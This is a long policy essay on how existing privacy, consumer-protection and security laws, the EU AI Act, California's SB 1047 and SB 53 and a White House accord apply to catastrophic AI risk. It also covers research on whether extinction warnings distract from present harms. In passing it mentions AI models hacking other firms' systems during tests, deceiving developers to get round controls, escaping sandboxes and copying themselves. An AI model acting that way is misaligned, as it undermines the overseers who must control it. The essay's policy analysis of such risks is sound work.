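In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a local school. OpenAI's systems had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account the previous June, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police. Its rule was to report "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI had found no evidence of imminent planning, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet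 privacy risks* (2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town, and the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. The company told the Canadian government that it would report a similar case under its new rules, and promised the police a direct point of contact, according to the technology law clinic CIPPIC. In September the province sued OpenAI in California. The attorney general complained that the company wouldn't give the province the shooter's conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). By the end of October, OpenAI was also in court challenging the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents about the case (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

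Civil-liberties advocates worried instead about surveillance. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) argued that making companies liable for not reporting users would encourage them to watch everyone more closely. He told BetaKit that OpenAI's approach sounded "quite reasonable", and asked for more openness about the standards. JCCF (2026), a Canadian civil-liberties group, warned that the new proposals could put people's private conversations with AI under state surveillance. OpenAI had already faced similar criticism when it disclosed that it might report users to the police. Futurism found that many people were furious, and pointed out that Altman had recently called for chats to be as private as talks with a doctor or lawyer.

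OpenAI's scanner worked in this case. More scanning or longer storage would not obviously have helped, because the company already had the conversations and had acted on them. The dispute is over how serious a threat has to be before a company reports it. Nobody knows whether a report in June would have prevented the attack. With a lower threshold, companies would report more people like the killer, but also many who are angry, ill or writing fiction. Some of them might then stop confiding in a chatbot, or move to an open model on their own computer, where nobody would see a warning sign.

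If a single user could kill millions, it would be reasonable to report users on much weaker evidence than for a suspected mass shooting. The hypothetical scanner above would then produce even more false alarms, so the pressure on privacy grows as models become more dangerous.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

The most promising approach is unlearning. If a company removes the most dangerous biological knowledge from the model that everyone uses, it has less reason to read everyone's conversations about biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping such knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users. Virologists would then have to prove who they are, but students could still get help with homework without doing so. This would work less well for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The approach also depends on the model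 not regaining the knowledge that was removed.

Governments can also watch a few bottlenecks instead of the whole population. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should make synthetic DNA to order, so that nobody needs a machine of their own. Similarly, governments could require identification only from customers who rent enough computing power to train a very capable AI model. Such a rule would leave most people alone, but a determined buyer could split an order between several companies, which would have to compare customer lists to detect it.

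A company that scans conversations can limit who reads them. OpenAI told The Star that its automated systems pass only critical situations to a limited human review. OpenAI and the Canadian government have reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, which would take some of the decision away from a private firm. A company could in principle also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had applied the agreed scanner to a conversation, though this wouldn't prove that it had done nothing else with the text.

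Differential privacy works well for telling the public how much monitoring goes on. Suppose a company reports 400 users to the police in a year and publishes the total with enough random noise to give ε = 1. The published figure would typically be off by about one, so people could see whether reporting had doubled, but they couldn't tell from it with any confidence whether a particular person was among the 400.

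## Whether laws made for present harms extend to catastrophic risk

The council's 2016 advice depended partly on the claim that redirecting a regulator of everyday harms towards catastrophic risk would be easier than creating a new regulator. Since then, several governments have used laws made for everyday harms against the companies that build the most advanced AI. Some attempts went surprisingly far, but most needed a connection to somebody's personal data, a misled customer or a product on the market.

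### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there.

The Garante used its existing power under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, to limit or ban the processing of personal data. According to Liguori and Foco (2023), it opened the urgent investigation on its own initiative, after the breach and heavy media coverage. The leak of chat titles led the Garante to challenge how OpenAI built its product. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that the Garante also found no sufficient legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train the model.

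The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) gave OpenAI until 30 April to tell people how it used their data, respect their rights over that data, and settle the legal basis for training on it. OpenAI cooperated, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April.

The Garante's order against ChatGPT is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to be able to stop a dangerous model quickly, because the regulator didn't have to win a court case first or show that the breach had seriously hurt anyone. But the model kept running outside Italy, and none of the conditions for lifting the order concerned what the model could do. A model trained mostly on chemistry papers and computer code could be far more dangerous than ChatGPT was in 2023 and give a privacy regulator much less to object to.

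The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* records. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up Europe's record as "one fine, zero survivors". PPC Land explains that the court, which published its reasons in May, ruled that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI and did not find the company innocent. The GDPR generally gives the lead to the regulator where a company is based, and OpenAI, which had no EU base when ChatGPT launched, set one up in Ireland during the investigation.

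The emergency order took ten days, while the fine took 19 months and didn't last. In a catastrophe, speed matters more than whether a fine holds up, but a company that expects to win in court later has less reason to cooperate in the first month.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the safety incidents

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has filled part of the gap with its power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which Congress gave it in 1938. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

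- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- The benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

The FTC has interpreted these words broadly. In 1998, in its first internet privacy case, it accused the website GeoCities of breaking its promises about users' data. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed with the agency, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, that careless data security could be unfair. Fortune (2024) reported that the agency began investigating ChatGPT under the same laws in 2023. In 2025 the agency demanded information from several companies about children's safety with chatbots.

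The next extension came on 14 October 2026, when the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that each was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that they were part of an investigation begun that summer.

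The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC could build a deception case by comparing what a company told its customers about safety with what its staff wrote to each other. Such a case would be hard to make when the company's chief executive has described the danger publicly, for instance on television.

An unfairness case has a different problem. When a model breaks into another firm's computers during a test, that firm isn't the developer's customer, although it may have customers of its own whose data the model exposed. The FTC needn't wait for an injury, because the law also covers practices "likely to cause" one. But it would still have to convince a judge that an injury was likely, and experts disagree about the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened.

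Even if the FTC won, it might struggle to write an order that a court would enforce. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because its requirement for "reasonable" data security was too vague. An order to make a model reasonably aligned would be even vaguer. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first offence under this law.

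The FTC's subpoenas could be valuable on their own. OpenAI was slow to reveal how serious its incidents were, and the FTC can now demand the internal records. It can learn about a near miss from those records, though few of its staff could use them to tell whether the next model will be worse.

### The case for using the laws we have

Some people think the existing powers are enough to start with and that talk of new ones is a distraction. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) took this view in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in *The American Prospect* in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. They complained that "mass panic" was the worst setting for making policy, and asked in their subtitle why anyone would panic "when you could just use existing laws". They were particularly suspicious of proposals to let the biggest AI firms coordinate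 a slowdown, which they saw as the beginnings of a cartel.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or defective products (Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*).

Khan's most interesting example was a 1934 Supreme Court case against R. F. Keppel & Bro., which sold penny sweets to children and hid a coin in the wrapper of a few. Rivals who wouldn't copy this, because they thought it wrong to teach children to gamble, lost business. The court let the FTC stop Keppel because its competitors had to either lose trade or take up "a practice which they are under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt". AI executives describe a similar dilemma when they say they would like to slow down but can't while others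 race ahead.

If courts accepted the comparison, the FTC could use those statements as evidence, but it would still have to identify the wrongful practice. Releasing a model after skipping its safety tests might qualify. Training a more capable model than last year's would be harder to call wrongful, because every AI company does it and several would deny feeling any moral compulsion against it.

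Khan's argument appeals to people with very different aims. Chisholm used the same slogan in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, written for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group. Khan wants new laws as well as enforcement of existing ones, according to IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* (2026). The two would probably stop agreeing at the first big case that existing law failed to cover.

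Existing law can also hinder efforts to prevent a catastrophe. If the leading developers agreed to stop training for six months, competition law might treat that as a conspiracy to restrict output. Alvaro Bedoya, another former FTC commissioner, thought any attempt by AI companies to get around those laws deserved "deep skepticism". Strict enforcement protects customers from a cartel, but it also makes it harder for companies to agree on a pause that each says it can't undertake alone.

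### Why acting after the harm is a problem

The usual objection to relying on these laws for catastrophic risk is that most of them act after somebody has been hurt. That is tolerable for a leaked customer list, because the fine for one leak gives other companies a reason to prevent the next. It works badly for a disaster that does more damage than the company responsible could pay for.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion builds a model with a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, a fiftieth as much. Even if courts never made a mistake, the threat of lawsuits would give the company reason to spend only about $10 billion on prevention, and nobody would be left to sue if the disaster were human extinction.

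In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) make a broader objection. They argue that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they rely on laws written for other purposes and industries, just as programmers build up "technical debt" when they take shortcuts that make later work harder. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety testing and also deal with competition and surveillance, because AI companies depend on markets for data and computing that nobody properly regulated.

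One of Ramzanali and Lenhart's examples shows that a government can use an old law before a disaster. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, citing national security. This intervention was stronger than Italy's and came from security law, but it ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent and less stable than ordinary rules. Export controls also mainly restrict who gets a technology, so they are a poor fit for a model that is dangerous to the company that built it.

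Governments can therefore act under existing law before harm is established. Italy's regulator and the Commerce Department both acted quickly on suspicion, but neither had a standing rule specifying in advance which tests a model must pass.

### How the EU's AI Act grew

The EU has come closest to such a rule, by extending a law for present harms while still drafting it. The AI Act, as the European Commission first proposed it in April 2021, regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and put duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. A model that could do many different things had no obvious place in this scheme.

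In 2021 the Future of Life Institute asked for the EU's AI Act to include rules on general-purpose AI. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating the act and made the lack of such rules hard to ignore. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct for the makers of general-purpose models, but the deal reached that December included binding duties.

Under the final text, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's introductory text lists dangers that would have seemed out of place in the first draft, including help with weapons, failures of control, and models that copy themselves. The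 developer's duties began to apply in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them through fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover and orders to withdraw a model from the EU market.

This is the best case for the council's view, because lawmakers added rules on losing control of AI to a bill about hiring software and credit scores. But the two parts have less in common than this suggests. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations doesn't depend on how anyone uses a model. National authorities enforce most of the rules on uses, while the Commission set up a new AI Office for the general-purpose models. Having a bill already under way saved lawmakers years, but the people and methods for the new duties still had to come from elsewhere.

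The amendment that took effect in July 2026 separated the two parts further by postponing the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that they moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Job applicants will therefore wait until December 2027 for protections that were in the original proposal, while the duties on systemic risk, which were added late, already apply. The Commission had justified the delay by the lateness of technical standards and the burden on business, which have little to do with extinction, though someone who believes the distraction argument could still point to the result.

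The same amendment banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The European Commission announced that the ban began to apply on 2 December. Lawmakers can evidently still add to the Act quickly when the victims are easy to identify.

The Act's main weakness as a protection against catastrophe is that its duties apply only when a company puts a model on the EU market. A developer that uses its strongest model only for its own research may avoid these duties, and several of the 2026 incidents involved unreleased models. The Act also exempts military and national-security uses.

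### California's direct approach

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was written to address catastrophic risk. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) |
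|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down completely | No requirement |
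| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million.

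In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

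The second objection uses the same reasoning as the first draft of the AI Act, in which a system's danger depends on how it is used. This makes sense for privacy and discrimination, but much less for a model that might break out of a test before anyone has used it. Reasoning suited to present harms therefore seems to have counted against a law on catastrophe. However, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also opposed the bill, and nobody outside the governor's office can say how much the reasoning mattered.

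After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency. SB 53 followed that advice and borrowed two tools from privacy and security law. First, companies must publish a policy and then follow it, as with the privacy policies on websites. Second, they must report incidents. Since 2003 California has required companies to notify people of data breaches, but under SB 53 they report to the state, even if no personal data has leaked. SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, which Europe's law may not cover.

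The definition of an incident is narrower than it sounds. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody is killed or injured. If a model deceives its developer to get round controls, that can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

California already had a privacy agency when it passed SB 53, but lawmakers had companies send the required reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The state reused the methods of privacy law but not its agency, and passing the bill took a separate campaign, which failed once before it succeeded.

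Two years after the veto of SB 1047, parts of it are returning through later laws and proposals. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that New York has a law similar to SB 53, and that Illinois will soon go further by requiring independent audits. California's proposals of November 2026 would bring back a form of emergency shutdown.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Under the accord, companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI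 and Meta had already disclosed incidents of roughly this kind.

The layers resemble how large companies check their accounts, which is a sensible model. But financial auditors work under laws with criminal penalties, while the Accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Khan responded in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure".

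The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are due.

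Several AI executives have praised FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, as a model for their industry. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency supervises its work. Ramzanali and Lenhart's account of FINRA suggests that AI auditing lacks such laws and supervision. Without them, an auditor who finds a serious problem can only tell the company paying for the audit.

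The older law could still help here. The FTC enforced website privacy policies when no law required companies to have them, by treating a broken promise as a deception. It could try the same with a company that publicly promised an audit and never got one. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the dates. The agency would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and the administration would have to want to punish companies it had just praised for signing.

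### From AI Safety to AI Security in Britain

The UK's AI Safety Institute moved in the opposite direction from the one the council had in mind. The government founded it in 2023 to study the dangers of the most advanced models. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it more work on ordinary crime, including fraud and child abuse images. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

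The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after a summit in Paris at which, as Brookings noted with approval, policymakers had moved away from existential risk. The institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks and launched the Alignment Project that July, although many people saw the new name as part of the same retreat. The main work it dropped was on bias, a present harm.

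The government therefore chose between kinds of harm more than between present and future harms. It kept the institute working on those that police and intelligence agencies already treat as threats, whether they were happening now or might happen later. That made the institute easier to defend to ministers who disliked the word "safety", but people worried about discrimination lost an ally.

Britain's institute can build a network like Zero Energy and test what a model will do to it, which goes well beyond anything Italy's regulator, the Garante, attempted in 2023. But the Garante could take ChatGPT offline without knowing how dangerous it was. The institute has no legal power to demand a model from a company or to stop a release, so if it found that a model was extremely dangerous, it would have to ask the developer to do something about it.

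## What the evidence shows about attention, money and research

People who read that AI might end humanity don't seem to worry less about the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this three times, on 10,800 people in total. Commenting on their work, Arvind Narayanan admitted that he had been wrong about distraction. For anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe, it matters more how worry about present harms affects concern about extinction, but there is much less evidence on that.

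### Extinction headlines and present worries

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. The first group's were about AI as a threat to humanity, the second's about the harms AI already causes, and the third's about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets differed only in content.

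Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways:

- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans and repeated the main measures from the first two.

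Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. With 69 tests, chance alone would produce three or four significant results (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so Hoes and Gilardi also gave P values adjusted for the number of tests.

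| Effect of extinction headlines on | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
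| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the February study, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, as we would expect if worrying about one increased worry about the other. That second effect was weaker in the June study and no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

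Only one result looks like distraction. In May, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the unadjusted value was well below it. Missing the threshold by 0.001 is not a good reason to dismiss the result, but the larger June study gives a better reason to doubt it, because it found a small rise instead. The June estimate has a margin of error of about 0.29 points, which makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely in that study. The two studies weren't identical, though. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one statement of each kind, while those in June rated all of them. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which would be a very small distraction even if it were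 real.

A larger doubt is how far the experiment's results apply to politics. Reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from three years of news coverage. The rating scales also let people give every risk a high score, whereas a minister with time for one bill has to choose among them. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks and offered them a petition on responsible AI development. Those measures come closer to forcing a choice, but the article reports only the ratings in its test for distraction.

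Hoes said in a University of Zurich news release that debate about long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

### Present worries and concern about extinction

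The experiment could also have shown whether reading about immediate harms reduces concern about catastrophe, because one group read only about those harms. The test would be whether that group worried less about extinction than the people who read nothing. The article doesn't report this test. Its figure plots how each group in the June study rated existential risks, but the text gives no estimate of the difference between these two groups. The title's claim that there is no distraction therefore covers only the effect of existential risk warnings on concern about immediate harms.

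The ratings do suggest that participants had little concern about extinction for present worries to displace. In June, they thought existential risks were much less likely than immediate ones and that AI was much less capable of causing them, though they rated the impact of both kinds of risk about equally.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study by campaigners, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about extinction had the least in every demographic group. The study also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 call for a pause, the statement on extinction and the first international summit on AI safety. They rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI.

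Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously. They want campaigners to talk about children and jobs because they expect this to create public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. If they are right, worry about present harms leads people to the later problem, and *d*, the direct work that present-day work displaces, is negative. But their experiment tested only the first step, not whether people who were upset by a suicide later supported limits on training more powerful models. A parent who wants chatbots kept away from teenagers might be satisfied with an age check.

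Psychologists have long suspected that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear pushes out an old one. Sisco and colleagues (2023) tested this for climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic, in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*. As people paid more attention to the virus, they paid less to climate change, but they did not become less worried about it.

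This could explain how Hoes and Gilardi can be right about worry while critics such as Richards and colleagues are right about attention. The comparison is imperfect because a pandemic and climate change are separate subjects, while the two AI concerns overlap. For example, a report that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers is about both a present security failure and AI's ability to get out of control. The two concerns should therefore compete less for attention, though they would compete more if a parliament had to choose between a bill on one and a bill on the other.

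The other finding is more worrying for people who favour present-day fixes. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein measured support for a carbon tax in six experiments, one on people involved in making policy. They told some participants that the government could also use a "nudge" that would put households on renewable electricity unless they opted out. Support for the tax was lower when the nudge was available. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of dealing with the problem at little cost.

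For AI, the equivalent would be an easy measure that reduces support for a more demanding one, such as voluntary audits that make a binding law seem unnecessary. This threatens catastrophe prevention more directly than the competition between worries does, since people could remain just as frightened and still believe that somebody had dealt with the problem. It should apply only when people see the small measure as a remedy for the large danger. Few people would think a ban on fake nude pictures protects them from a superintelligence, but people might well think the White House Accord does, because the companies and the president presented it as a way to control "Super Intelligence".

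Hagmann and colleagues also found that when they told people how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax, and people still supported the nudge. That suggests a government can adopt a modest AI measure without weakening support for a stronger one, provided it doesn't exaggerate what the measure does. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on AI policy.

### What happened after the warnings of 2023

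In 2023, Grunewald examined what happened to concerns about today's AI when extinction was in the news, rather than asking people what they think. Swoboda and colleagues cite this analysis against the distraction argument. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

The evidence on policy was mostly reassuring. Besides President Biden's executive order, Grunewald pointed to bipartisan bills that members of Congress introduced between June and November on issues such as deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November was an exception. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with dangers related to extinction, and the fourth with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and other international meetings were better places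 to handle present harms. That may be true, but organisers would say the same if the summit had no room for those harms. The bills are weak evidence too, because introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

Grunewald also analysed Google searches. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3. For most of the other topics, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates assume that, apart from general interest in AI, nothing hidden affected both kinds of search, and Grunewald accepted that this was unrealistic. Copyright is also far too broad a topic for searches about it to show much about interest in AI.

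Prominent critics of the extinction warnings, including Emily Bender and Narayanan, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings, so the warnings didn't silence them. This growth doesn't show that the public cared more about privacy or bias, because some people probably followed them for the dispute itself.

The grants are the most concrete evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided before the statement appeared. Two or three large grants are also weak evidence about a whole field.

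The evidence makes it unlikely that the warnings of 2023 caused a collapse of interest in present harms, but a smaller effect could easily have gone undetected. The evidence ends within a year of the warnings, and it wasn't designed to show whether concern about present harms took anything away from work on catastrophic risk.

### Money in 2025 and 2026

Funding for AI safety has since grown very quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

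| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

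The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. The 2026 total is also too high because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, not only those from AI. Even so, funding has clearly increased substantially.

The largest comparable effort on present harms is much smaller. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a coalition of ten foundations that will spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. Not all of this will go to research on AI's harms. Members have to make grants in at least one of five areas, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* lists as democracy, education, artists, work and personal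 security. Only personal security is close to the security and privacy work that might help prevent a later catastrophe.

The coalition has started slowly. Its first grants, in May 2026, totaled just over $18 million, according to Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* (2026). Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026) lists the Center for Democracy and Technology, which commented on the White House's plans in 2016, among the groups that received $500,000 each.

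On these figures, funders concerned with catastrophic risk will outspend the coalition by about 18 to 1 in 2026. This ratio is misleading, though a critic could cite it as evidence of a distraction. It leaves out other foundations that fund work on present harms, and everything that companies and governments spend on security and privacy. For example, lists of grants don't include what a bank spends on testing its chatbot for leaks.

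A ratio also can't show what the donors would have done otherwise, but a comment in the July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* is more useful. According to the comment, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and AI's greater prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. The growth therefore came mostly from donors who already cared about catastrophic risk, not from foundations that had abandoned privacy or civil rights. This supports Scott Alexander's guess in 2021 that critics who hoped to redirect the money would be disappointed. It is equally good evidence against the reverse complaint, since Ford and MacArthur probably wouldn't have given their money to alignment research.

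The new money may make displacement more likely. The OpenAI Foundation funds work on cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of models, so these causes can now compete inside one budget. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes most of its grants to reduce existential risk, has announced a prize of $5–20 million for AI companies that let one another inspect their security, including the risk of a model escaping from its sandbox. Here, donors worried about extinction are paying for work on a present-day security problem, and neither concern seems to have lost by it.

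### Two research fields that rarely meet

Researchers on AI safety and AI ethics mostly ignore each other in print. Ethics here means research on harms to people and groups, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took the 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences. Much safety research never appears at a conference, so they took the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection of published work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

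An AI model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly the paper engages with the other field's positions, and from 1 to 4 on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Counting 3 and 4 as high, and 1 and 2 as low, on each score gives four modes of engagement.

| Mode | What such a paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignores the other field or mentions it only in passing | 3,373 |
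| Compartmentalized coexistence | Connects the two fields' concerns without discussing the other field's positions | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discusses those positions and connects the concerns | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Discusses the other field mainly to reject its view of the problem | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers that the model could read in full. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but their scores don't distinguish refusing from having no reason to bring it up, so the figure sounds worse than it is. A paper on a faster way to test a model for jailbreaks, for example, doesn't need to discuss hiring discrimination. Disengaged papers that do refer to the other field make up 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers.

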